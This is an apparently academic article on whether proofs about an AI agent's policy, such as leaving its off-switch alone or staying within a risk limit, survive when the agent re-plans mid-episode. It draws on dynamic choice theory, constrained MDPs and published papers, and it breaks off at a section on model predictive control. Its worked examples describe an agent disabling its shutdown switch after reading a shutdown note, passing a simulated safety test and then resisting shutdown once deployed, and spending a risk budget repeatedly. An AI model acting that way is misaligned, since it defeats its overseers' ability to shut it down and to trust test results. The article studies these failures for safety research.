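# Do guarantees about an AI agent's policy hold when the agent re-plans mid-episode?

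## What a guarantee about a policy says, and what re-planning does

A policy-level guarantee is a mathematical proof about the plan an AI agent would choose before it starts work. It usually shows that the best plan available to the agent has a certain safety property, such as leaving the off-switch alone. AI safety researchers have looked for such proofs since about 2015, because an agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep running until it reaches that goal. But many agents choose a plan again as they work, and a proof about the first choice may not apply to later ones. Economists and philosophers have studied the human version of this problem, called dynamic choice, since the 1950s.

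Suppose an agent's job is to move a company's records into a new database over 100 steps. Before it starts, its designers prove that its best plan never touches the off-switch. At step 50, the agent reads in a log that the operators intend to switch it off at step 60, before the job is finished. It then re-plans the remaining steps. Can the designers still rely on the proof to predict what the agent will do?

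### Policies, histories and re-planning

Stripped to its decisions, the scene is a small tree.

```
step 0        step 50: the log      step 50: the choice

start ---+--- routine entries --+-- leave the switch alone
         |                      +-- disable the switch
         |
         +--- shutdown note ----+-- leave the switch alone
                                +-- disable the switch

stay idle --- episode ends
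```

An episode is one run of the agent, from its first decision to its last. A history is everything the agent has done and observed up to some point in the episode, such as "started, then read the shutdown note". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define it as a function from finite histories to actions, and most work on AI agents uses some version of that definition.

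The agent in the tree has three points where it might have to act and two options at each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Four of these begin with "stay idle" but still specify actions for step 50, which they never reach. These unused entries will matter shortly.

To judge a policy ex ante is to judge it before the episode begins, with nothing yet observed: the agent weighs each way the episode might go by its probability. The designers' proof concerns the policy that comes out best by this standard. Re-planning is a different act. The agent stands at a later history, looks only at the continuations still open to it, and picks the best of them by the preferences it has at that point. ("Prefers" means here that the agent's method of evaluation ranks one option higher, and nothing about an inner life.)

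An agent that reads the note and acts on the policy's existing entry for that history is still following its original plan. Re-planning makes a difference only when the agent's fresh choice differs from that entry. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether a consumer who is free to reconsider his spending plan later will stick to it if everything has turned out as he expected. Preferences are dynamically consistent when the answer is always yes, that is, when the continuation the agent prefers at a later history is the one its original plan prescribed there. When the answer is no, the designers' proof is still correct, but it applies to a plan the agent no longer follows.

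### How strong is the guarantee?

This report refers throughout to two safety properties, corrigibility and shutdownability. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, whether by shutting it down or by changing its preferences. Shutdownability is narrower and requires only that an agent not resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

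A proof that an agent has one of these properties can cover very different amounts of ground.

An average guarantee holds in expectation over whole episodes. An example is a guarantee that the probability of the database agent disabling its switch is at most one in a thousand. If the shutdown note appears in one episode in a thousand, the agent could disable the switch every time it reads the note and still satisfy this guarantee. In general, if the failure probability over all episodes is at most δ, the failure probability given a history of probability p is only guaranteed to be at most δ/p. This bound is weak when p is small, and the histories that matter for shutdown are likely to be rare.

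An on-path guarantee holds at every history the policy can reach. The database agent leaves its switch alone after routine entries and after the note, however rare the note is.

An every-history guarantee also covers histories that the policy would never produce. Suppose the agent has disabled the switch, and the operators tell it to reconnect the switch. A policy that never disables the switch never reaches this situation, so an on-path guarantee doesn't cover it. Under an every-history guarantee, the agent reconnects the switch.

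Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers guarantees of more than one strength. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five terms, in descending order of weight: deference to the human, preservation of access to the switch, truthfulness, caution about irreversible effects, and ordinary task reward. In a game of one round, the agent can act at once, wait for human approval, or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting scores −1, so waiting gains twice the deference weight over acting. Nayebi sets that weight high enough that this gain exceeds the largest combined advantage acting could have on truthfulness, caution and task reward. Every optimal policy therefore waits, and it leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged at all reachable histories, which makes this an on-path guarantee.

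His theorem for agents that act over many rounds is of the average kind. It allows for errors in learning the five terms and in planning, and it bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step at any point in the episode. The bound contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term per round, where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. The theorem also requires each safety margin to exceed the most that all later rounds could add or take away. The smallest margin is at most the fourth-largest weight, and the theorem's cap on one round's utility is more than four times that weight, so this condition can be met only if γ is below 1/9. At γ = 0.1 the factor passes a billion by the tenth round, so the total error would have to be under a billionth of the smallest margin for the bound to rule anything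 out. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance for an agent at step 50.

Histories the policy never reaches matter because bugs, tampering and re-planning can all put an agent in one. An agent that drops its plan at step 50 has left the path, so an on-path guarantee does not apply to anything it does from step 51 onwards.

Ex ante choice also cannot supply an every-history guarantee by itself. A history that a policy never reaches has probability zero under that policy, so the entry for it doesn't affect the policy's value at the start. The four idle policies in the tree therefore tie exactly, including the one that would disable the switch after both kinds of log. A proof that the *best* policy behaves well at such histories needs a further requirement. One candidate is subgame perfection, a condition from game theory that Lattimore and Hutter define for a single agent over time.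 It requires that at every history, reachable or not, the agent could not do better by its preferences at that time if it changed only its action at that step. This condition covers the histories that the policy never reaches, but it concerns preferences and does not itself require safe behavior. Even an every-history guarantee is about the entries in a policy, so it describes the agent only if the agent acts on them.

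### Three agents and a gym membership

When an agent's plan conflicts with its preferences, what it does depends on how it chooses. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows this with a simple example. An agent can buy a gym membership or go home. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise or go home. If it exercises, it then enjoys the benefits, and the episode ends. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits, and 0 for going home.

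The agent discounts hyperbolically, so a reward t steps away has the weight d(t) = 1/(1+t). An immediate reward counts in full, one a step away counts for half, and one two steps away counts for a third. Skalse and Abate chose this form because behavioural research suggests that it fits people better than the exponential discounting that most of machine learning assumes.

At the start, the full plan of buying, exercising and enjoying is worth

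−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1.

Going home at once is worth 0, and buying and then going home is worth −1, so the full plan is best. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of that same plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1,

and going home is still worth 0. The agent now prefers to go home.

The agent has learned nothing between the start and the gym door; the only change is that exercise is now immediate instead of one step away. Exercising is worth the effort only if the weight on its benefits is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the weight on the exercise itself. At the start that ratio is two-thirds (a third against a half), so the agent plans to exercise. At the gym door it has fallen to a half, so the agent decides not to.

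| Agent | How it chooses | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys, exercises | +1 |
| Naive | Picks the best plan afresh at each step, and assumes it will keep to it | Buys, goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Reasons back from the end, and picks the best plan it will in fact carry out | Goes home without buying | 0 |

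The naive agent does worst. It pays for a membership on the strength of a plan it is about to abandon, and by its own first evaluation it would have been better off doing nothing. The sophisticated agent works backwards: at the gym it would go home, so the real choice at the start is between −1 for a wasted membership and 0 for none. The resolute agent collects the +1, though it has to exercise at a moment when it would rather not. (Whether an agent can do that, or ought to, is in dispute, although Hey reports a laboratory experiment in which most of the human subjects behaved this way.)

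Suppose the designers' safety case for this example rested on a correct proof that the best policy ex ante is to buy the membership and then exercise. The resolute agent follows that policy to the end. The naive agent buys the membership but then doesn't exercise. The sophisticated agent never adopts the policy, so it departs from it at the first step by not buying. It does satisfy a weaker guarantee, "never buys without exercising", but only because it never buys. An agent can therefore satisfy a guarantee in a way its designers didn't intend, and whether they would accept that depends on what they wanted the agent for.

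The agent can also get the +1 if the gym charges a fee of 2 to any member who skips the session. After buying, going home is then worth −2 and exercising −1, so even an agent that re-plans will exercise. The sophisticated agent foresees this and buys. The fee is a commitment device, meaning anything that removes or penalises a later option so that an earlier decision stands. The agent never pays the fee, and would accept a small charge at the start to have it in place. Strotz's human examples include Christmas savings clubs and joining the army. Resoluteness produces the same behaviour as a commitment device without changing the decision tree, but it requires the agent to act against its current preference.

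### When does a plan survive the passage of time?

Strotz also worked out which ways of discounting avoid such reversals, assuming that the weight on a future date depends on how far away it is. An old plan is sure to stay best at every later date only if the remaining dates keep the same weights relative to each other. Otherwise, some plan that trades one date against another will be reversed. In Strotz's illustration, a person who in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the division in 1957 only if the two years have kept their relative importance. Only exponential weights meet this condition for all dates. They have the form kᵗ, where each further step into the future multiplies the weight by the same number.

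In the gym example with exponential weights 1, 0.6 and 0.36, the full plan is worth −1 − 9.6 + 10.8 = +0.2 at the start, and after the purchase the remainder is worth −16 + 18 = +2. Both values are positive, so the agent buys and then exercises as planned. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies under exponential discounting are the same as the optimal policies.

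The result depends on the assumption about distance, which summaries often leave out. An agent may instead attach weights to fixed dates. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights change in any way as the agent ages, and find that plans stay consistent exactly when the weights at each age are a rescaling of the original ones. Exponential discounting meets this condition. So does valuing every step equally up to a fixed final step and nothing after it, which naturally describes an agent with one job and a deadline.

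An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not qualify, and Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which such an agent never collects any reward. The agent can stop at any step and take a reward, which grows the longer it waits: 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and so on towards 1. It gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps. At the first step it plans to wait and take 2/3 at the second. When it reaches the second step, the reward one step ahead is again slightly larger, so it makes a new plan to stop there instead, and it continues to postpone stopping forever. Small departures from consistency do much less harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss, as judged at the start, by roughly the sum of the step-to-step changes in the weights, so rounding errors in an exponential discount are not a concern.

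Discounting is only one source of time-inconsistency, and probably not the main one for AI agents. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, list others, including preferences that penalise the variance of an outcome and preferences that distort probabilities. They illustrate probability distortion with a gambler who enters a casino planning to keep playing while winning and to leave once losing, but does the reverse once at the table. In all these cases, as in the gym example, the agent evaluates the same continuation differently from different points in the tree.

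Neither of the two agents that re-plan is reliably safer than the other. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents that multiply the costs and rewards of the present step by a factor b greater than 1. When the task is to reach a goal at the lowest cost, a sophisticated agent incurs at most b times the minimum cost, while a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When the task is to collect rewards, the naive agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, but the sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share, because foreseeing its own later choices can rule out good plans as well as bad ones.

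An agent's type can also change. Hu and Zhou have a naive agent face the same problem repeatedly, each time planning as if it will later act as it did in the previous round. In a problem of T periods, it behaves exactly like a sophisticated agent after at most T − 1 rounds. A designer who tests an agent on its first few episodes may therefore be testing a different type from the one that later runs.

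### Where the three types come from

Strotz described two of them. The "spendthrift" is a consumer who keeps revising his plan without noticing the pattern, while the other type practises "consistent planning" and rejects any plan he will not follow through. According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Peter Hammond named the second type "sophisticated" in 1976 and extended the analysis beyond consumer theory. Hammond's example was a person who would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but who will not want to stop once addicted. The naive person becomes an addict, and the sophisticated one never starts. The tree has the same shape as in the gym example, but here the agent's own action changes its preference, whereas in the gym example the passage of time was enough. This difference matters for AI agents whose goals can change.

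The philosopher Edward McClennen later introduced the resolute agent in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In its chapter *Connections*, he presents resolute choice as a solution for agents whose way of evaluating options does not fit standard expected-utility theory and who would otherwise be dynamically inconsistent.

### The test

We can now ask the same three questions about each proposal for a corrigible or shutdownable agent. What does the proof guarantee, and at which histories? What does the agent prefer after reaching a later history? If the two differ, what do the resolute, the naive and the sophisticated agent each do?

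For the database agent, the designers proved that the best policy ex ante is to start the job and leave the switch alone whatever the log contains. Suppose that after reading the shutdown note, the agent would prefer to disable the switch. The resolute agent still leaves it alone. The naive agent disables it at step 50, although it had planned until then to leave it alone. The sophisticated agent knows at step 0 what it would do on reading the note, so it cannot carry out the policy in the proof. Depending on which it prefers, it either stays idle and never does the job, or starts the job intending from the outset to disable the switch if the note turns up.

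## An agent with one fixed goal: when re-planning changes nothing

If the database agent plans to leave its switch alone and then prefers to disable it at step 50, the way it evaluates plans must have changed. The standard agent of decision theory never changes how it evaluates plans. It has one utility function, which assigns a number to every complete episode, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. When it observes something, it updates by conditioning, which means it discards the episodes that the observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. Under a few further conditions, this agent can re-plan at every step and never find a better plan than its original one.

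### Why the best plan stays best

Suppose a finished job is worth 10 to the agent, and a job that ends early at step 60 is worth 4. The shutdown note appears in one episode in a hundred. The designers subtract 8 for disabling the switch, so disabling it and finishing the job is worth 2.

At the start, the policy of leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94. The policy of disabling it after the note is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 = 9.92. Once the agent has read the note, the comparison is between 4 and 2. The difference of 0.02 at the start is just the later difference of 2 multiplied by the probability of the note, so the two comparisons must favour the same option. The same holds for smaller penalties:

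| Penalty | Leave alone, at the start | Disable after the note, at the start | Leave alone, after the note | Disable, after the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.94 | 9.92 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 9.94 | 9.94 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 9.94 | 9.95 | 4 | 5 |

The general proof works in the same way. Let π be the best policy ex ante, and let h be a history that π reaches with probability P(h) greater than zero. The value of π at the start has two parts:

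V(π) = (contribution of episodes that miss h) + P(h) × V(π given h).

Suppose that at h some other continuation is better than the one in π by an amount g. Consider a new policy that uses this continuation from h onwards and follows π everywhere else. The agent is as likely as before to reach h, and episodes that miss h contribute the same value as before. The new policy's value is therefore higher than π's by P(h) × g, which is more than zero. This contradicts the assumption that π was the best policy at the start.

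In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call it well known that, for an agent that remembers its past, a policy is optimal if and only if no other continuation does better at any point the agent reaches. They add that the agent can also find an optimal policy by reasoning backwards from the end, treating each decision as if a separate person with the same goal were making it. The resolute, naive and sophisticated agents therefore all get the same value, and they can behave differently only where options tie.

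The proof has four premises, and each excludes some agents or some problems.

- The utility function at h is the one the agent had at the start. Hyperbolic discounting breaks this premise, as in the gym example.
- The agent's probabilities at h come from conditioning. An agent that overreacts to the note is evaluating different odds from the ones it planned with.
- The agent remembers enough to change what it does from h onwards without changing what it does anywhere else.
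- What the agent plans to do after h affects neither the chance of reaching h nor the episodes that miss it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* has a name for this condition, "plan-independent probabilities".

The proof puts no restriction on what the utility function rewards.

### Hammond's argument in the other direction

Maximising expected utility is enough for consistency, and Peter Hammond has argued since 1988 that it is also close to necessary. His *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* starts from three requirements. The agent's behaviour must be defined for every finite decision tree. Its behaviour at any point must be the same whether the tree from that point on stands alone or forms part of a larger tree. And the results of its behaviour must make sense as a choice from all the results the tree makes possible, so the shape of the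 tree cannot matter. From these he derives a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom. If small changes in probability also never cause jumps in behaviour, the agent maximises expected utility.

Independence means that if an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, it also prefers a gamble between p and any third lottery r to the same gamble with q in place of p. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) gives the short version of the argument, which uses two decision trees. In the first, the agent chooses between p and q and takes p. In the second, chance determines whether the agent receives r or faces the same choice between p and q. If only what lies ahead matters, the agent takes p again. Viewed from the start of the second tree, it has chosen the gamble between p and r over the one between q and r, as independence requires.

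Many people's preferences break the axiom. In Maurice Allais's 1953 example, they prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) splits these choices into stages. In the second choice, the agent first learns whether its ticket is among the 11 in 100 that can still win. If it is, the agent can take $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. An agent that takes the certain million carries out the plan it ranked lower at the start. An agent that gambles instead would reverse its ranking in the first choice if that were staged the same way. The reversal happens even though the agent's taste for money never changed and it updated its probabilities correctly.

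Critics disagree about which premise to give up. Mark Machina and Edward McClennen reject the idea that only what lies ahead should matter. For Machina, a risk that the agent ran and survived still counts in its later choices. Teddy Seidenfeld accepts that the agent will take the certain million but denies that this is irrational, because the better plan was never available to an agent that would choose that way. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* concludes that the argument relies on two conflicting standards of success, judging a choice both by the prospects open at that moment and by those open at the start. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* uses weaker assumptions to defend a version of independence, and counts Allais's preferences as irrational.

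A designer can use Hammond's result without settling what is rational. If an agent looks only at what lies ahead and its preferences violate independence, then in some decision tree it will abandon its best plan. To keep such an agent on its plan, a designer has to let the past influence its choices, which makes those choices harder to compute. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that this invalidates dynamic programming, the standard method of solving a long problem backwards from its last step.

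### Ties, impossible histories and rough planning

Re-planning can undo a guarantee even for an expected-utility agent, most simply when two policies tie. With a penalty of 6, leaving the switch alone and disabling it are equally good, both at the start and after the note. The designers can prove that one optimal policy leaves the switch alone, but an agent that re-plans at step 50 may pick the other optimal policy. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defines a plan as a set of acceptable strategies, and consistency as a condition on the whole set. By this definition, the agent can stay consistent while moving from one strategy in the set to another. Many learning agents store only the value of each action, and Skalse and Abate note that several optimal policies can share the same values. Such an agent has no record of which policy the designers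 checked.

Over a finite episode, an agent that re-plans always behaves as some optimal policy would, however it breaks ties. A proof that *every* optimal policy leaves the switch alone, like Nayebi's for a single round, therefore still holds when the agent re-plans. Designers can also preserve a guarantee by having the agent keep its old plan unless another is strictly better. Either approach matters most for shutdown proposals that make an agent indifferent on purpose.

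Histories of probability zero cause a different failure. In the example with the penalty of 8, a fault could disconnect the switch even though the designers' model treated this as impossible. Under the policy they checked, the agent would then reconnect the switch. But after the note, reconnecting it leads to shutdown and a value of 4, while leaving it disconnected lets the agent finish for 10, with no penalty because the agent didn't disable anything. So when the agent re-plans, it leaves the switch disconnected. The splicing proof doesn't rule this out, because it multiplies the gain of 6 by a probability of zero.

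Hammond's early work left out zero-probability events. He considers this excusable for a single decision-maker, but not for games, where the theory has to describe how players react to a move that was never supposed to happen. Safety engineers likewise need to know how an agent would react to faults and tampering. His remedy is to give such events infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The agent compares policies by ordinary expected utility first and uses the infinitesimal part to break ties. In the example, its best plan at the start would then be to leave the switch disconnected after the fault. This would not make the agent safer, but the designers could find the problem by reading the plan.

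The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum, which real planners rarely do. With a penalty of 5, the best plan is to disable the switch after the note, but it beats leaving the switch alone by only 0.01. A planner that is accurate to within 0.05 might return the safe plan, and the designers might check and approve it. After the note, the difference between the options is 1, far more than the planner's margin of error, so if the agent runs the same planner again, it disables the switch. In general, a plan within ε of the best can fall short by as much as ε/p at a history of probability p. Errors too small to notice at the start can be large at rare histories, and re-planning corrects them in whichever direction the utility function favours.

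An agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, like the one that kept postponing its reward, can also reverse its plans. An agent that reads the note at step 50 but plans only five steps ahead has no reason to disable the switch until step 55, when the shutdown first falls within those five steps.

### When the plan affects earlier events

Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), describes a problem that breaks the premise of plan-independence. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth

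0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, though, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so an agent that re-plans refuses.

The proof fails at the splice, even though the agent's utility function, conditioning and memory are all correct. Replacing "pay" with "refuse" gains $100 in episodes where the coin lands tails, but loses $10,000 in episodes where it lands heads, which never reach that choice.

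A resolute agent pays after tails and collects $4,950 on average. Many AI alignment researchers call this approach "updatelessness". The sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to pay, so it cannot carry out the better policy. The naive agent intends to pay but then refuses, and because Omega goes by what the agent would actually do, the agent gets nothing on heads either. Either of these two agents could use a commitment device if it heard about the game in advance. Nesov suggests a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, but in his version of the game the agent learns of it only after the toss, when it is too late to sign one.

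One argument that paying is rational uses a symmetrical version, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents that pay are certain to end up $9,900 better off. But a commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse Omega. If the agent will meet only one of the two predictors, paying is the better policy only when the chance of meeting the second is below 4,950/14,950, or about a third. A plan chosen ex ante therefore depends on the probabilities the agent had before it knew which problem it faced, and Nesov's critics see no reason to defer to those probabilities once the agent has better information.

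An ordinary safety test can create the same structure. Suppose designers show the agent a simulated shutdown note and deploy it only if it leaves the switch alone. With a penalty of 5, a policy of complying gets the agent deployed and is worth 9.94. An agent that would disable the switch is not deployed and gets 0, so the best policy, judged in advance, is to comply. Once the agent has been deployed and reads a real note, however, disabling is worth 5 and complying 4, so an agent that re-plans at that point will disable the switch. A perfect test would have screened out such an agent, but an imperfect one might let it through.

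The theorem can also fail when the agent forgets. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, an absent-minded driver has to leave a motorway at the second exit. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. His best plan is to leave at any exit with probability 1/3, which is worth 4/3 on average. When he reaches an exit, he calculates a 3/5 probability that it is the first. If he then chooses a new probability of leaving at this exit and any later one, he prefers 2/3. The only plan he would not change when he reconsiders it this way is to leave with probability 5/9, which is worth less by the original evaluation, about 1.19.

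Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to leave at the other exit with probability 1/3, then leaving now and driving on both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not required. For an AI agent that loses part of its history, the answer depends on whether it was built so that a fresh choice covers only the present step or also every later step that looks the same.

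### Consistency preserves bad plans too

When all the premises hold, re-planning does not protect the designers from a bad plan. An exact planner with a penalty of 5 plans from step 0 to disable its switch if it reads the note. At step 50 it does so, whether it follows the old plan, makes a new one or foresaw its choice. With no penalty, it values disabling the switch at 10 and leaving it on at 4.

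To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed what the agent would gain by staying on. That gain is 6 in this example, but it depends on the task. If the finished job were worth 100 instead of 10, even the penalty of 8 would fail, both at the start and at step 50. The designers can at least read the agent's intentions from its plan. If the plan at step 0 includes "disable the switch after the note", they should expect the agent to do it at step 50, unless someone changes its utility function first.

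## A limit on total risk that is applied afresh at each step

The designers can replace the penalty with a limit, c, on the expected number of unsafe acts over the whole episode. The agent then picks the most useful policy that satisfies the limit.

The standard model for limiting total risk is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent moves between states, and its current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds a cost to each action and caps the expected total cost, counted from the starting state. Because the cap limits an average over the possible courses of an episode, an agent that re-plans halfway through needs a rule for how much of the cap still applies.

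### Ten steps and ten fresh limits

Suppose the database agent must complete ten steps and can do each by a slow, safe method or a shortcut. Each shortcut has an independent 10% chance of corrupting a record, which counts as one unsafe act. The shortcut saves 10 minutes at the first step, 9 at the second, and so on down to 1 at the tenth. The designers set the limit at 0.1 expected unsafe acts. A single shortcut uses all of it, so the best policy takes the shortcut at the first step and uses the safe method for the other nine.

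Suppose the agent re-plans at the second step and applies the limit of 0.1 afresh to the steps that remain. A plan to take one shortcut now and none later satisfies that limit, so the agent takes a second shortcut. If it does the same at every later step, each plan is within the limit, but the agent takes ten shortcuts in total. The expected number of unsafe acts is then 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

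| Agent | Shortcuts | Minutes saved | Expected unsafe acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Step 1 only | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Naive | All ten steps | 55 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Sophisticated | Step 10 only | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

The sophisticated agent knows that at step 10 it will have a fresh limit and will use it to take a shortcut. At step 9 it counts that future risk towards its total, which leaves too little of the limit for a shortcut at that step, and the same is true at every earlier step. It therefore stays within the designers' limit but takes its only shortcut at step 10, where a shortcut gains it the least.

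### A limit shared between branches

In the ten-step example, the re-planning agent ignores the risk it has already taken. But a fresh limit can go wrong even when the agent has taken no risk so far. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gives an example in which the only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle, the rule that an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it reaches. Most planning methods rely on this principle.

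*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives a numerical example. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. The agent first moves at random, with equal probability, to either a region or a state y. In the region, it has no decisions to make and spends 20% of its time in bad states. At y, it chooses once between two actions. Action *a* earns $10 a step and keeps the average within the limit. Action *b* earns $20 a step and puts the agent in bad states 10% of the time. Calculated from the start, *b* brings the average to 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the best policy within the limit picks *a*. An agent that applies the limit afresh at y counts only the 10%, which is within the limit, so it picks *b*.

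A resolute agent picks *a*, while the naive and sophisticated agents both pick *b*. The episode's only decision comes after the chance event, so the sophisticated agent has no earlier choice that foresight could change.

Chong and colleagues calculate the limit under which the original plan is still optimal at y. The other branch is equally likely and exceeds the overall limit by 7.5 percentage points, so the risk at y has to be 7.5 points below it, at 5%. They suspect this would not satisfy Haviv. An agent at y knows it has escaped the bad region, yet it gives up $10 a step because of what would have happened there.

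The adjustment can also loosen the limit, which is more worrying for safety. In another example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and has a small chance ε of winning a lottery. Without a win, the best plan within the limit leaves them broke 20% of the time. The adjustment assigns all of the unused 10 percentage points to the winning branch, where the limit becomes 20% + 10%/ε. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the limit is 1,020%, which nobody can exceed, and the optimal policy after a win is to squander everything. As the δ/p bound showed, an average guarantee always permits bad behaviour at rare histories, and an agent that optimises under such a guarantee has a reason to behave badly there.

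*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) calls this "stochastic self-destruction". Its example is a rover that has to cross a cave with expected wheel damage of at most 5. If the rover heads for tunnel A, its sensor is equally likely to report rocks or clear ground. Carrying on causes expected damage of 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of clear ground, an average of exactly 5. The best policy therefore carries on even when the sensor reports rocks, and earns an expected reward of 12.

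This time, re-planning makes the agent safer. After a report of rocks, the rover applies its limit of 5 to what lies ahead, rejects tunnel A and switches to tunnel B. In simulations, re-planning cut average damage from 5.19 to 3.25, but it also cut the reward from 12.00 to 6.12. A sophisticated rover would head for tunnel B from the start and earn 10. So designers can't tell from a proof of the average guarantee whether re-planning will raise or lower the risk. An average is a sum over steps and branches, so an agent that re-plans one part of the sum needs to know how much of the limit the other parts use.

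### Carrying the unspent limit forward

The usual repair is to make the remaining limit part of the state. It starts at d₀ = c, and after each action it falls by that action's expected cost:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − (expected cost of the action at step t).

Each new plan must then keep its expected cost within dₜ. In the ten-step example, the first shortcut reduces the remaining limit from 0.1 to 0, so the agent will take no more shortcuts, however often it re-plans.

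The agent has to subtract the risk of each shortcut it took from the limit, whether or not the shortcut caused an accident. If it subtracted only corrupted records, a shortcut that corrupted nothing would leave the limit unchanged, so the agent would keep taking shortcuts until the first accident. The expected number of unsafe acts would then be about 0.65, still more than six times the original limit.

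Counting actual damage does work for a stricter kind of limit, one that every run has to satisfy. *Saute RL* (2022) tracks a remaining safety budget in this way, and in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) the budget is the number of units of damage the agent can still suffer. But a budget of less than one corrupted record would rule out every shortcut. Haviv also favoured limits that hold with certainty, but no policy can meet one in his own example, because half of all runs end in the 20% region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. Under that limit, the original plan and the re-planned one both choose *b*, and the designers have to accept an overall average of 15%.

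Tracking the remaining limit is not quite enough. Ho and colleagues tested a planner that updated its remaining limit and re-planned at every step, but each new plan had to respect that limit only on average over its branches. In one rock-sampling problem, the share of runs that exceeded the total limit rose from 51% without re-planning to 78% with it. Their full repair requires each plan to stay within the remaining limit at every history it can reach. With that rule, the agent never exceeded the total limit in any of the six test problems. The rule turns the average guarantee into an on-path one, although it still bounds only the expected cost at each history.

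The repair usually lowers the reward. In the cave the rover earns 10 instead of 12, and in the largest rock-sampling problem the score drops from 10.78 to 6.61. The repair also makes planning harder, since the same situation with two different remaining limits now counts as two states. In one test, Ho and colleagues set the limit too high to matter. After five minutes of computing, their method scored −1.4, against 1.90 for a standard constrained planner, because it treated repeated visits to the same situation as new ones. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that McMahan and Zhu have proved hardness results for costs that must stay within bounds at every step with certainty.

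A fixed penalty for risk avoids the bookkeeping. Chong and colleagues give conditions under which the best policy within a risk limit is also the one that maximises reward minus a constant penalty per unit of risk. An agent that uses this penalty has one fixed goal, so the consistency theorem applies to it. If the database agent's penalty for a corrupted record is 95 minutes, each shortcut has an expected penalty of 9.5 minutes and is worth taking only at the first step, however often the agent re-plans. But if the shortcuts in its next job save twice as much time, it will take six of them, for an expected 0.6 unsafe acts, which is six times the limit.

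### Controllers that re-plan at every step

Control engineers have safety proofs for systems that re-plan constantly. Model predictive control plans T steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. A plan can be safe for all T steps and still leave the system with no safe option afterwards. For example, a car may be unable to avoid a wall just beyond its planning horizon.

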